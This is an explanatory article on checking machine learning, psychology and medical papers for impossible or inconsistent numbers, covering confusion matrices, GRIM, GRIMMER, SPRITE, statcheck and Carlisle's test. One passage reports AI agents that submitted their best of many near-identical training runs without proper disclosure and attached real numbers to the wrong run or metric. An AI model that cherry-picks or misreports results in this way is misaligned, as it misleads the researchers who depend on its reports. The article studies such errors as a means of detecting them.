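# Detecting implausible or inconsistent results in machine learning research

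## What makes an empirical claim implausible or inconsistent?

Error detection in machine learning research is the search for results that cannot be correct as printed or are too good to be likely. A reader can do much of it with the paper and a calculator, by recomputing one reported score from the others or comparing a score with other methods' scores on the same task. Someone who also has the code and data can look for mistakes in the experiment or rerun it. Psychologists built similar checks earlier. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a program called statcheck recomputed roughly 250,000 p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect, and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers.

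A flag is a stated reason to doubt a result, not a finding of error or misconduct. Much of the difficulty lies in getting from a flag to such a finding.

### The parts of an empirical claim

Most empirical papers in machine learning claim that a model learned from one set of examples, got a certain score on another set, and beat some other method's score. The model is a program, and training adjusts many numbers in it until its answers fit the first set of examples, called the training data. The second set, called the test set, is kept out of training because a model can memorise its training examples and score well on them without having learned anything that carries over to new cases. The other method, called the baseline, is a simple or established one used for comparison.

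In an invented example, a group trains a model to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays and tests it on 300 new images, 100 with pneumonia (the positive cases) and 200 without (the negative cases). The model gets 270 right, an accuracy of 90%. Always answering "no pneumonia" would get 200 right, or 67%, so 67% is the baseline for judging the model's accuracy.

Many datasets come without a predefined test set. Authors can set aside a random part of the data, but the score will depend somewhat on which cases they set aside. The usual remedy is cross-validation, in which they split the data into parts called folds and test on each in turn after training on the rest. Every case is tested once, and the authors normally report an average over the folds.

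### From counts to scores

Behind a classification score stands a confusion matrix, the counts of right and wrong answers of each sort. For the X-ray model it might look like this:

| | Model answers "pneumonia" | Model answers "no pneumonia" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 images with pneumonia | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) |
| 200 images without | 10 false positives (FP) | 190 true negatives (TN) |

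The common scores all come from these four counts.

| Score | Meaning | Formula | X-ray model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all cases that the model gets right | (TP + TN) / all cases | 270/300 = 0.900 |
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of actual positives that the model finds | TP / (TP + FN) | 80/100 = 0.800 |
| Specificity | Share of actual negatives that the model correctly calls negative | TN / (TN + FP) | 190/200 = 0.950 |
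| Precision | Share of cases called positive that are positive | TP / (TP + FP) | 80/90 = 0.889 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 160/190 = 0.842 |

The harmonic mean of two numbers is twice their product divided by their sum. It is closer to the smaller number, so a model needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1. The AUC, another common score, cannot be computed from the four counts alone. It is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

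Authors rarely print the confusion matrix. But *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) points out that once a reader knows how many positives and negatives are in the test set, only two of the matrix's four counts can vary freely. Five or six reported scores therefore all depend on the same two whole numbers and cannot vary independently. Rounding loosens this constraint a little, since a printed 0.945 stands for anything between 0.9445 and 0.9455.

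### Three kinds of problem

Results are inconsistent when they contradict each other. If a table gives a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.70 and an F1 of 0.85, at least one entry is wrong, because F1 is a mean of precision and recall and cannot be larger than both. A reader can spot this error without knowing anything about the task or the data. A figure can also contradict the text about it. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025), a set of test questions for AI models, collected 384 inconsistencies from 353 papers at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences. The most common were mismatches between a figure and the text and contradictions within a single figure.

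Other reported scores are consistent with each other but not with the described experiment. The documentation of mlscorecheck, a free software package by Fazekas and Kovács, gives an example with a test set of 100 positives and 200 negatives and a reported accuracy of 0.9567, sensitivity of 0.8545 and specificity of 0.9734. With 100 positives, sensitivity could be 0.85 or 0.86, but not 0.8545. Accuracy must equal the average of sensitivity and specificity weighted by class size, which is about 0.934 here, not 0.9567. The three scores would be consistent on a test set with about 14% positives, but a third of this one is positive.

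Fazekas and Kovács stress that such a test involves no statistical guesswork. It checks whether any confusion matrix could produce the reported scores. If none could, either the scores are wrong or the reader has misunderstood the experiment. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that the scores are right, because many wrong scores are arithmetically possible.

The remaining problems are numbers that are possible and match the description, but conflict with what is known about the task, the data or earlier methods. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) examines political science papers in which complex models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old method. The gap was suspicious even without checking the arithmetic, and it almost disappeared once the errors were corrected. A claim can also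 conflict with a simple fact about the data. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a paper that gave the size of a well-known dataset as 30 million pairs when it has about 0.3 million.

A conflict with earlier scores is a matter of degree, and a real advance can also produce one. An F1 above both precision and recall, however, is impossible with any method.

### What can lie behind a flag

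Misprints are a common cause of implausible or inconsistent results. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) used an AI agent to regenerate tables from 23 software engineering papers and found 20 mismatches between the papers and their released code or data. In nine, the released version differed from the one used for the paper. Five were copying errors, four were rounding errors, and only two came from mistakes in the released material. One copying error turned 0.15 into 1.15, and another produced 8.13 × 10^285960 where the code gave 8.58 × 10^506. The study chose papers whose experiments ran in reasonable time and gave the same output every time, so these counts are a poor guide to how often more serious problems occur elsewhere.

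Correct results can look impossible when a paper doesn't disclose its evaluation protocol. Suppose the X-ray group had used two folds with 50 positives each. The model made no mistakes on one fold, but on the other it found 30 of the 50 positives and raised 10 false alarms. Averaged over the folds, precision is 0.875, recall is 0.800 and F1 is 0.833. A reader who doesn't know these are averages would compute an F1 of 0.836 from the precision and recall and see a contradiction.

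A method as described will not reach the reported score if the paper omits or barely mentions steps that raised it. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, report that image segmentation researchers sometimes set a record by combining several models, or by pooling predictions over altered copies of each test image, and barely mention this in the paper.

A bug is code that does something other than what its authors intended. Two of the 20 mismatches involved faulty releases. In one of these, a script that counted lines of code had a stray plus sign and a missing term, and it returned 1 where the paper reported 14.

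Leakage is information in training or evaluation that would not be available in real use, such as images of the same patient in both the training and test sets. It usually inflates the score.

Selective reporting means publishing only the flattering results of experiments that did take place. Hicsonmez and colleagues mention authors who train a model several times and publish the best saved version, which may explain results that nobody else can reproduce. Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise a 2026 case study in which AI agents did many near-identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset, and disclosed this in passing or not at all. Most of the claimed improvement disappeared once the investigators removed the selection.

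The remaining explanation is fabrication, where no experiment produced the number. It seems to be less common than misreporting a real result, at least in papers written by AI agents, although people tend to suspect it first. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numerical claims in 18 such papers against the agents' own files. Among the claims without proper support, about four in five were real numbers from the wrong run, metric or experiment. The sample comes from a single benchmark, and the proportion can't be assumed to hold for human authors.

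The reported numbers are rarely enough to tell these causes apart. The sensitivity of 0.8545 on 100 positives might be a misprint. It might also be an unreported average over 20 training runs, since 1,709 hits out of 2,000 is exactly 0.8545. But averaging would not explain the accuracy, so it can't account for the whole table. A different test set with fewer positives would explain all three scores, and so would a made-up table. Deciding between those two requires asking the authors or checking their files.

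Leakage and selection are even harder to detect, because they don't make the reported numbers inconsistent. If test answers leak into training, the model still produces a real confusion matrix, and all the scores computed from it will be consistent with each other. A competent forger could also produce consistent scores by computing them from an invented confusion matrix.

Checking a reported number against the output files may not show whether it is correct. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that searching an agent's output for the reported value accepted 87–95% of misplaced numbers, because the value did appear in the output but belonged to something else. They built a stricter checker, and human annotators confirmed 78 of the 85 claims it certified. But of the claims it could not certify, the annotators traced 57% in one sample and 72% in another to a proper source. So failing to verify a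 number is weak evidence that the number is false.

### Why reviewers see mostly text, and what code adds

Peer reviewers are supposed to catch these problems, but they mostly just read. NeurIPS (2026) allows nine pages of main text and encourages authors to upload code in a separate file. Its guidelines for reviewers of datasets and evaluations make reading the supplementary material optional (NeurIPS, 2026). According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, ICLR and the large computer vision conferences CVPR and ICCV also make it optional for reviewers to look at code.

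Workload explains much of this. Bianchi and colleagues note that submissions to ICLR grew from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026. Understanding someone else's code takes hours, and rerunning it may require expensive hardware. Running submitted code is also a security risk. NeurIPS warns reviewers that it does not vet the code and advises them to run it only in an isolated environment.

Often a paper has no public code to read, though estimates of how often differ. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to review 56,800 papers from five AI conferences and found that the share of empirical papers documenting open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. Hicsonmez and colleagues, using a partly different set of conferences, found public code for 40–50% of papers, depending on the venue, and the share fell at all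 five venues in 2025. The gap may come partly from the choice of venues and partly from papers that link to repositories containing only a "code coming soon" notice, sometimes for a year or more.

When code and data are available, a reviewer can check things that the text cannot show, such as whether the researchers split the data before or after processing it, which settings they used, and which cases they dropped. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that most reviews of errors in a field cover only the papers and therefore undercount errors. *SciCoQA* (2026), a benchmark of mismatches between papers and code, sorts them into steps that the code performs differently, steps missing from the paper, and steps missing from the code. Such mismatches can arise innocently, for example when different people write the paper and the code, when someone simplifies a description for readability, or when a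 late change never reaches the manuscript.

In one case from *ReproBridge* (2026), a project on making papers easier to reproduce, the learning rate (how far the model moves at each training step) was 10^-4 in the paper but 10^-3 in the released code. A reader would have had no reason to question the paper's figure without checking the code. Comparing the two shows that they are inconsistent, but not which setting produced the published results.

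AI reviewers may do some of the reading that humans do now. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the full submission files, including any code, of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. For one paper on simulating molecules, an agent found that the central calculation used a standard solver without guarding against a kind of input that makes the solver fail, and a small test made it crash. The manuscript describes no safeguard, so a human with only the text could have asked about one but not shown the failure.

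Results seem more likely to hold up when researchers share their code and data. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, fully or partly reproduced 86% of the articles that came with code and data, compared with 33% of those with data alone. However, the groups had only seven and fifteen articles, respectively, and careful researchers may be more willing to share.

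Hicsonmez and colleagues propose an intermediate option in which authors submit the training logs, the model's raw predictions and the script that turns predictions into scores. A reviewer could then recompute the main reported score without using the rest of the code. Five experienced reviewers tried this, and it took them about 5 minutes with a short script and 45 minutes to an hour with a long one. The check would catch many misprints and scoring bugs but would not reliably catch data leakage, and Hicsonmez and colleagues concede that a determined author could forge the files.

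## Which reported averages are impossible for the sample size?

Psychologists and medical researchers learned to check a paper's numbers without its data partly because authors often did not share the data. Heathers, Anaya and colleagues (2018), in *Recovering data from summary statistics*, cite one group that asked 141 authors for data and got it from 38, and another that got it from 21 of 49. (Their text gives the first share as 23%, but 38 out of 141 is 27%, which is just the sort of slip these methods catch.)

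### Averages of whole numbers

The simplest method is the GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which Nick Brown and James Heathers introduced in *The GRIM Test* (2016). Suppose 28 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and a paper reports an average of 5.19. The answers must add up to a whole number, and 5.19 × 28 = 145.32, so the nearest possible totals are 145 and 146. But 145/28 rounds to 5.18 and 146/28 rounds to 5.21, so an average of 5.19 is impossible.

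The granularity of an average is the smallest step by which it can change, which is 1/28, or about 0.036, for whole-number scores from 28 people. Only 28 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings (.00 to .99) can therefore occur, so if an error produced a random ending, GRIM would catch it 72% of the time. With 90 people it would catch only 10%, and with 100 or more it would catch none, because every two-decimal average is possible. Each extra decimal place raises this 100-person limit tenfold.

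Brown and Heathers could test 71 of 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals. Of these, 36 had at least one impossible average and 16 had several. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received nine datasets. All nine confirmed at least one reporting error, and three of the articles needed extensive corrections. GRIM and a related test also helped uncover errors in a series of papers from Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab about prices at an all-you-can-eat pizza buffet. The raw data showed that the lab had misstated many sample sizes and miscalculated some values.

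The position of the impossible averages in a table can suggest a cause. A single one may be a misprint. If each column is a group of participants and each row is a question, several in the same column suggest that the reported size of that group is wrong, and several in the same row suggest that some people skipped that question.

### When a possible average looks impossible

Many people now post GRIM results on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers, and some of them misapply the test. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes how. The most common mistake is using GRIM on data that were never whole numbers. Age is a typical example, because some researchers record it in completed years and others calculate it from dates of birth. A mean age that fails GRIM is therefore evidence of an error only if the researchers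 used completed years.

A reported average may also combine several answers from each person. In a dispute over whether men can smell women's sexual arousal, a critic found several impossible averages among the reported ratings. The original researchers replied that each person's score combined two or three ratings, so the critic should have divided by two or three times the number of people. Dividing that way made some of the averages possible. The 5.19 above would also be possible if each of the 28 people answered three questions, giving 84 answers, because 436/84 rounds to 5.19.

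A single missing answer has a similar effect. If one of the 28 people skipped the question, 140/27 also rounds to 5.19. When the raw data for one psychology paper later became available, the impossible average turned out to come from a harmless mix-up over group sizes.

A dropped trailing zero can also make an impossible average look possible. With 16 people, an average can be 3.4 when rounded to one decimal, but it can't be 3.40 when rounded to two. If a table shows 3.4 where the other entries have two decimals, a reader can't be sure which was meant.

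The 2026 commentary may be too strict about rounding. It counts two averages from a trial with 40 patients per group, 5.67 and 5.77, as borderline failures. But 227/40 is exactly 5.675 and 231/40 is exactly 5.775. Authors and software differ in how they round a final 5, and Brown and Heathers's original rule allows rounding in either direction, so both averages pass. The journal later retracted the trial's article over other concerns, about its data and p-values.

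### Standard deviations

The standard deviation (SD) measures how far values typically lie from their average. *The GRIMMER test* (Anaya, 2016) extended GRIM to SDs by using a computer to list the SDs that whole-number data can produce. Aurélien Allard later found an algebraic way to do the check, which is easier to follow.

Take the 28 people again, now with a possible average of 5.18, which means that their answers add up to 145. If Q is the total of the squared answers, then

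SD² = (Q − 145²/28) / 27.

Suppose a paper reports a sample SD of 1.20 for 28 whole-number scores that total 145. Before rounding, the SD could be anything from 1.195 to 1.205, which puts the sum of the squared scores between 789.4 and 790.1. That sum must be a whole number, so it would have to be 790. But squaring a whole number doesn't change whether it is odd or even, so the sum of the squares must be odd whenever the total is odd. Since 145 is odd, the sum can't be 790, and the reported SD is impossible. The nearest possible SDs are 1.19 and 1.22.

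Unlike GRIM, GRIMMER can give a different result depending on which of the two common SD formulas was used. Dividing by 28 instead of 27 makes Q 791, an odd number, and an SD of 1.20 becomes possible. Researchers often don't report which formula they used. In Python, the usual language of machine learning, the NumPy library divides by the full count by default, while pandas divides by one less. GRIMMER also loses power as the SD grows, because the possible values get closer together. Anaya recommends it for small samples, small SDs and figures with many decimals.

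DEBIT, the descriptive binary test, applies to data that can only be 0 or 1, such as whether a patient recovered. For such data, the average and sample size determine the SD. If 7 of 20 patients recovered, the average is 0.35 and the SD is √(0.35 × 0.65 × 20/19), or 0.49. If the paper reports an SD of 0.45, at least one of the average, the SD and the sample size is wrong.

### Rebuilding the sample

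GRIM and GRIMMER don't account for the limits of a scale. Suppose 20 people answer on a scale from 1 to 7, with a reported average of 1.50 and an SD of 1.82. Both figures pass, but with an average so close to the bottom of the scale, the largest possible SD for 20 answers is 1.57. An SD of 1.82 would require an answer outside the scale, such as a 9.

Heathers and colleagues wrote SPRITE (sample parameter reconstruction via iterative techniques) to find such cases. It starts with a random set of answers that has the right average. It then raises one answer and lowers another by the same amount, which changes the SD but not the average, and repeats this until the SD matches the reported one or it runs out of attempts. For samples under 1,000 on ordinary rating scales, it usually finds several solutions within seconds, and it can handle samples well above GRIM's limit of 100 people.

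SPRITE can also show that a mathematically possible result is strange. For example, every reconstructed sample might have nearly everyone at one end of the scale and a few people at the other, which may not make sense for the question. SPRITE searches randomly, so it can miss a solution, although Heathers and colleagues report that it almost always finds one if one exists. It also can't tell which of several solutions is the real dataset. A newer program, CLOSURE, lists every sample that fits the reported figures. *An overview of tools for detecting irregularities in reported summary statistics*, by Jung, Hussey and Elson, presents CLOSURE along with web versions of several of the other tests.

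### Recomputing p-values

Psychology papers usually report a statistical test in a fixed format, such as "t(28) = 1.75, p = .046". The first number, 28, reflects the sample size, and the second, 1.75, measures the size of the difference relative to the noise. The statcheck program, by Sacha Epskamp and Michèle Nuijten, finds results in this format and recalculates p from those two numbers. In this example it would get 0.091 instead of 0.046. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05, so the error would change the paper's conclusion.

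It may not be an error, though. A one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, halves the p-value, and half of 0.091 is 0.046. The program allows for this if the paper mentions a one-tailed test, but some papers use one without mentioning it.

Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2016), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology*, ran statcheck on papers published in eight major journals between 1985 and 2013 and found inconsistencies in about half of them. Most were small, but about one paper in eight had an inconsistency that may have changed a conclusion. These more serious errors were more common among results reported as significant than among nonsignificant ones, which could mean that researchers check disappointing results more carefully.

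Thomas Schmidt objected in 2016 that statcheck can't handle corrected p-values. Researchers who run many tests are supposed to adjust their p-values upwards, because some tests will look significant by chance. If they print the adjusted p-value beside the original test statistic, the two don't match and statcheck flags the result, while a paper that wrongly skips the correction passes.

Nuijten and colleagues replied in 2017 by comparing statcheck's results with those of researchers who had checked papers by hand. Depending on the settings and the definition of an error, statcheck found 85.3% to 100% of the real inconsistencies and correctly accepted 96.0% to 100% of the correct results. They conceded that corrections were more common than they had first estimated, but found that these did not explain the high rate of inconsistencies in psychology.

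That reply supports the survey better than it supports any single flag. If one p-value in ten is wrong and the program performs at the bottom of both ranges, about three flags in ten are false. The obvious way to check a flag is to look in the paper for a correction or a one-tailed test. Psychologists also argued over whether to post statcheck's results publicly.

James Heathers and David Robert Grimes published GRIM-U, a GRIM-like test for the Mann–Whitney U test, in 2026. The Mann–Whitney test ranks the values from two groups together and compares the groups' ranks. When the groups are small, the test statistic can take only a few values, so only a few p-values are possible. *Nonparametric tests* (2014) gives the example of groups of six and four, which have 210 ways to divide the ranks between them but only 25 possible values of the statistic. With these group sizes, an exact two-sided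 p-value can't be lower than 2/210, or about 0.0095.

Polytechnique Insights' *How to spot errors in medical research publications* describes GRIM-U as the first tool from the Medical Evidence Project, which looks for unreliable papers that affect medical practice. Retraction Watch, whose publisher also runs the project, reported in January 2026 on its check of a surgical device study with six rats. Heathers said that the main p-values "were either inconsistent or impossible". Gabriel Crone, a graduate student who has published on these methods, agreed that the anomalies were somewhat concerning, but said nobody could determine the cause without the raw data or more detail on how the researchers ran the tests.

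### Trials whose groups match too well

John Carlisle, an anaesthetist, developed a test for randomised trials, in which chance decides which patients get a treatment. Such trials usually include a baseline table, which shows the patients' age, weight and so on at the start and is unrelated to baseline methods in machine learning. Any differences between the groups at that point must be due to chance, so p-values calculated for each row of the table should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Someone inventing the data would probably make the groups look alike without realising that this produces too many high p-values.

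To combine the rows, Carlisle converts each p-value to a z-score, its position on a standard bell curve. He adds the z-scores, divides by the square root of their number and converts the result back to a probability. For example, p-values of 0.90, 0.85, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90 are unremarkable individually, but chance would produce a set at least this high in only about one trial in 300.

According to Heathers and colleagues, Carlisle's 2012 analysis with this method played a decisive part in confirming fraud by Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist who had more than 180 retracted papers by 2018. In 2017 Carlisle applied the method to 5,087 trials from anaesthetic and general medical journals. More than 1% of them had a combined probability below 0.00001, which would occur by chance in one trial in 100,000.

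Some of these extreme results had ordinary explanations. One hepatitis trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* had a value of 0.00002, but one of the three rows in its table was the sum of the other two. Without that row, the value is 0.001. A psoriasis trial had a value of 0.006 because its SDs were apparently labelled as standard errors, which implied that the patients' ages had an SD of about 80 years. With the labels corrected, the value is about 0.79.

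Mascha, Vetter and Pittet criticised the method more generally in *An Appraisal of the Carlisle-Stouffer-Fisher Method* (2017). The calculation treats the rows as independent, but heavier patients, for example, tend to have higher blood pressure. It assumes simple randomisation, whereas many trials balance their groups on characteristics such as age, which makes the groups more alike than chance would. The three also warned that the method is unreliable when a table has few rows. Yes/no characteristics such as sex are a further problem. *Distribution of p-values under the null hypothesis for discrete data* (freerangestats.info, 2025) simulates many such comparisons and shows that their p-values are not evenly spread, because only a limited number of values can occur.

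Carlisle anticipated part of this. In his 2017 paper he discusses related rows and accepts that he must have made some mistakes, and the title refers to "other reasons" besides fabrication. The Open University similarly says that the method's assumptions do not always suit the data, but that it is a fairly simple way of finding trials that deserve more scrutiny. That seems right, especially given what happened with PREDIMED, a large Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet. After the survey flagged it, the investigators discovered a problem other than fabrication. Some sites had not randomised properly and had, for instance, put members of the same household on the same diet. The journal retracted the paper and published a corrected version in 2018.

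### The checklist for medical reviews

Medical researchers have built several of these tests into *INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for people who write systematic reviews, which combine all the trials on a question. They narrowed 76 candidate checks to 21 through two survey rounds, each with more than 130 experts, and a series of meetings. Some of the checks concern retractions, ethical approval and copied images. Those on results include checks for impossible averages and variances in whole-number data, statistical errors, and implausible starting characteristics of patients. According to Jung and colleagues, Cochrane, which publishes many of the most influential medical reviews, will require the checklist in all its reviews of health research.

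The checklist has no pass mark. A "yes" answer indicates a possible problem. Two reviewers are supposed to judge independently whether the trial raises no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns. They should leave out trials with serious concerns from the review. Wilkinson and colleagues insist that the checklist is not a test for fraud, because it generally can't rule out an honest mistake. When 40 users tested the draft, they needed a median of 45 minutes per paper.

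### Test scores in machine learning

GRIM applies to machine learning almost unchanged. Each answer to a test question scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, so accuracy is an average of whole numbers. An accuracy of 88.0% on a 30-question test would mean 26.4 correct answers, which is impossible in a single run. If the score is an average over several runs, the number of answers is 30 times the number of runs, so 88.0% may be possible.

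| Runs averaged | Total answers | Possible scores nearest to 88.0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 86.7% (26 correct), 90.0% (27) |
| 2 | 60 | 86.7% (52), 88.3% (53) |
| 3 | 90 | 87.8% (79), 88.9% (80) |
| 4 | 120 | 87.5% (105), 88.3% (106) |
| 5 | 150 | 88.0% (132) |

So 88.0% is impossible for one run or for the average of four, but five runs can average exactly 88.0%. Up to ten runs, only five and ten work. If a paper reports one run or four, a reviewer can reasonably ask about the score. If it doesn't give the number of runs, 88.0% is no evidence of an error, but it suggests that there were five or ten. A score printed as "88%" is much less informative, since two runs with 53 correct answers in total would also round to it.

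Most papers report accuracy as a percentage with one decimal, or three decimals as a proportion, so GRIM can only detect impossible scores when there are fewer than 1,000 answers across all runs. On a test of 500 programming tasks, a single run can only score a multiple of 0.2%, so 72.3% is impossible. But if the researchers dropped 23 tasks that wouldn't run on their computers, the score is possible, because 345 correct out of 477 is 72.3%. On a test set of 10,000 images, even a percentage with two decimals is always possible.

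Averaging rounded scores can produce a false alarm. Four runs on the 30-question test with 26, 26, 27 and 27 correct answers have a true average of 88.3%. An author who rounds each run first will average 86.7, 86.7, 90.0 and 90.0 to get 88.35. The paper may then report 88.4%, which is impossible for four runs. GRIM also fails on tests that award partial credit. The denominators of F1 and precision depend on the model's answers, so these metrics need to be checked using the confusion matrix instead.

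The check used for SDs in psychology also works for variation between runs. If five runs on a 30-question test give 132 correct answers in total, they can't all have the same score, because 132 is not divisible by five. The SD is smallest when three runs score 26 and two score 27, which gives 1.6 or 1.8 percentage points depending on the formula. A reported "88.0 ± 0.5" therefore can't be the SD over five runs. It could be the standard error over ten runs, which is the SD divided by √10.

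DEBIT's formula can also help check error bars. The X-ray model from the previous section got 90% of 300 images right, so the standard error due to the choice of test images is √(0.9 × 0.1/300), or 1.7 percentage points. If the paper printed 90.0 ± 0.3, the 0.3 would have to measure something else, perhaps the variation between training runs on the same images. SPRITE is most useful where machine learning papers resemble psychology papers, such as when people rate a model's answers from 1 to 5.

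Machine learning researchers often compare two methods over three or five training runs, and the logic of GRIM-U suits such small samples. With three runs each, an exact two-sided Mann–Whitney test can't give a p-value below 2/20, or 0.10, even if every run of one method beats every run of the other. A paper that reports p = 0.03 from such a test therefore contains an error. But a value just under 0.05 may come from the normal approximation that some programs use, which is poor for so few runs and gives 0.0495 for the same data.

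statcheck itself has little to work on, because machine learning papers seldom print the test statistic along with the p-value. Carlisle's method transfers worst. A random division into training and test sets resembles a randomised trial, and a reader could compare the two parts if the paper described them. But authors often balance the parts on purpose, and the features of a dataset are rarely independent, so both of the main objections to the method apply.

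An AI assistant could do the arithmetic for all of these checks, but it must first find the right numbers. In a student thesis at Leiden University, Pleunes tested AI-driven versions of statcheck and GRIM, and only the statcheck version worked well enough for practical use. The inputs for statcheck usually appear together in one line of text, while for GRIM the program has to match an average to a sample size that may be pages away.

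## Can all the reported scores be true at once?

GRIM checks one average at a time. The scores in a classification paper also limit each other, and a reviewer can check some of these limits by hand and the rest by computer.

### Accuracy, F1 and precision

Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by class size. If π is the share of positives in the test set, then

accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity.

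Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so it must lie between them. *A new baseline for retinal vessel segmentation* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2021) lists a paper with an accuracy of 0.9759, a sensitivity of 0.9649 and a specificity of 0.9480. The accuracy is higher than both, so the three scores can't come from the same set of predictions.

The formula also works backwards. Solving it for π gives

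π = (specificity − accuracy) / (specificity − sensitivity).

The X-ray model had a specificity of 0.950, an accuracy of 0.900 and a sensitivity of 0.800, so π = (0.950 − 0.900)/(0.950 − 0.800), or one third. A reader can compare this with the share of positive cases in the test set the paper describes. The estimate is poor when sensitivity and specificity are close, because rounding the scores then changes it a lot.

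F1 must lie between precision and recall. If a paper gives only precision and F1, a reader can still check whether any recall would fit. Recall can't exceed 1, so F1 can't exceed 2 × precision / (1 + precision). With a precision of 0.40, for example, F1 can be at most 0.57.

Sensitivity, specificity and the share of positives together determine precision:

precision = π × sensitivity / (π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)).

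For the X-ray model this gives a precision of 0.889. With the same sensitivity and specificity, precision would be 0.64 if only 10% of the test cases had pneumonia, and 0.14 if 1% did. So if a paper describes a test set with 10% positives but reports a sensitivity of 0.800, a specificity of 0.950 and a precision of 0.889, the scores probably come from a more balanced set, perhaps made by dropping some negatives or duplicating positives.

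### AUC from one pair of scores

Most classifiers give each case a number, such as an estimated probability of pneumonia, and label the case positive if the number is above a cutoff. Sensitivity and specificity describe the model at one cutoff. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity, the share of negatives wrongly labeled positive, across all cutoffs. The AUC is the area under this curve.

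Knowing one point on the curve is enough to limit the area under it, because the curve never falls from left to right.

- The area is smallest if the curve stays at zero until it reaches the known point, jumps up to it, and then stays flat until the right-hand edge. That leaves a rectangle with an area of sensitivity × specificity.
- The area is largest if the curve starts at the height of the known point, stays flat until it reaches the point, and then jumps to 1. The area is then sensitivity + specificity − sensitivity × specificity.

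The X-ray model's AUC must be between 0.76 and 0.99. If a paper reports a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 each, an AUC of 0.80 is impossible, because the minimum is 0.81.

These limits are wide, but Van den Hout's *The Area under an ROC Curve with Limited Information* (2003) also derives narrower ones for concave curves, which get steadily flatter from left to right. For these curves, the minimum AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and if both are at least 0.5, the maximum is 1 − 2 × (1 − sensitivity) × (1 − specificity). The X-ray model's AUC would then lie between 0.875 and 0.98. But a curve drawn from a finite test set is a staircase, usually with small dents, so an AUC slightly outside the narrower range is not an inconsistency. Stein's *General bounds on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* similarly distinguishes "well-behaved" from "pathological"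 curves, and applies the limits to Covid-19 tests and credit card fraud.

An AUC that equals the average of sensitivity and specificity to the last digit is suspicious because it suggests that the authors calculated it from the model's final yes/no answers instead of the underlying probabilities. The ROC curve then has only one point between its two ends, and the area under the straight lines joining the three points is exactly this average. *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (2019) warns that such an AUC can mislead and that its value depends on how the software treats ties. Such an AUC is possible, but it is a poor measure of how well the model ranks cases and isn't comparable with ordinary AUCs.

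### Errors in predicted quantities

Some models predict a quantity, such as a house price, instead of a class. Papers on these models usually report some of the following scores:

- the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average size of the errors
- the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of the squared errors
- the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the MSE
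- R², which is 1 − MSE/variance, where the variance measures how much the true values in the test set differ from each other.

RMSE can't be smaller than MAE, because squaring gives large errors extra weight. According to an article in Eos, the two are equal when all errors have the same size. At the other extreme, when all the error comes from one case, RMSE is √n times MAE, where n is the number of cases.

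An example in the mlscorecheck documentation has 100 cases, a variance of 0.0832 and an R² of 0.9897. The MSE must then be 0.0103 × 0.0832 = 0.00086, and the RMSE 0.0293. The MAE cannot exceed the RMSE, so a reported MAE of 0.0254 is possible but 0.03 is not. The package checks only this upper limit. With 100 cases, the RMSE can be at most ten times the MAE, so an MAE of 0.002 would also be impossible, but the package would accept it.

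Papers often don't report the variance of the target values, but it is the same for all models tested on the same data, so MSE / (1 − R²) should be the same in every row of the table. A row with an MSE of 4.0 and an R² of 0.80 implies a variance of 20, and a row with 3.0 and 0.90 implies 30. At least one of these rows must be wrong, unless the paper uses a different definition of R², such as the squared correlation between predictions and true values.

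### How averaging breaks the rules

All of these rules assume that the scores come from a single set of predictions. Many papers report averages over cross-validation folds, and most of the rules don't hold exactly for averages.

| Rule for one set of predictions | For averages over folds |
|---|---|
| Accuracy lies between sensitivity and specificity | Holds if every fold has the same share of positives |
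| F1 lies between precision and recall | F1 can be below both, but not above the harmonic mean of their averages |
| Sensitivity, specificity and share of positives fix precision | Holds only approximately |
| Sensitivity and specificity limit the AUC | Can fail in both directions |
| MAE is at most RMSE | Always holds |
| MSE / (1 − R²) is the same for all models | Holds only approximately |

The AUC rule, for example, can fail when sensitivity and specificity are averaged over folds. Suppose a model ranks every positive above every negative in each of two folds, so its AUC is 1. In one fold the cutoff is too low, which gives a sensitivity of 1.0 and a specificity of 0.6. In the other it is too high, which gives 0.6 and 1.0. Both averages are 0.8, and the formula wrongly puts the maximum AUC at 0.96.

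The accuracy rule can be far off only under more extreme conditions, such as when one fold is 90% positive and another is 10% positive. But most researchers use stratified folds, which all have nearly the same class shares.

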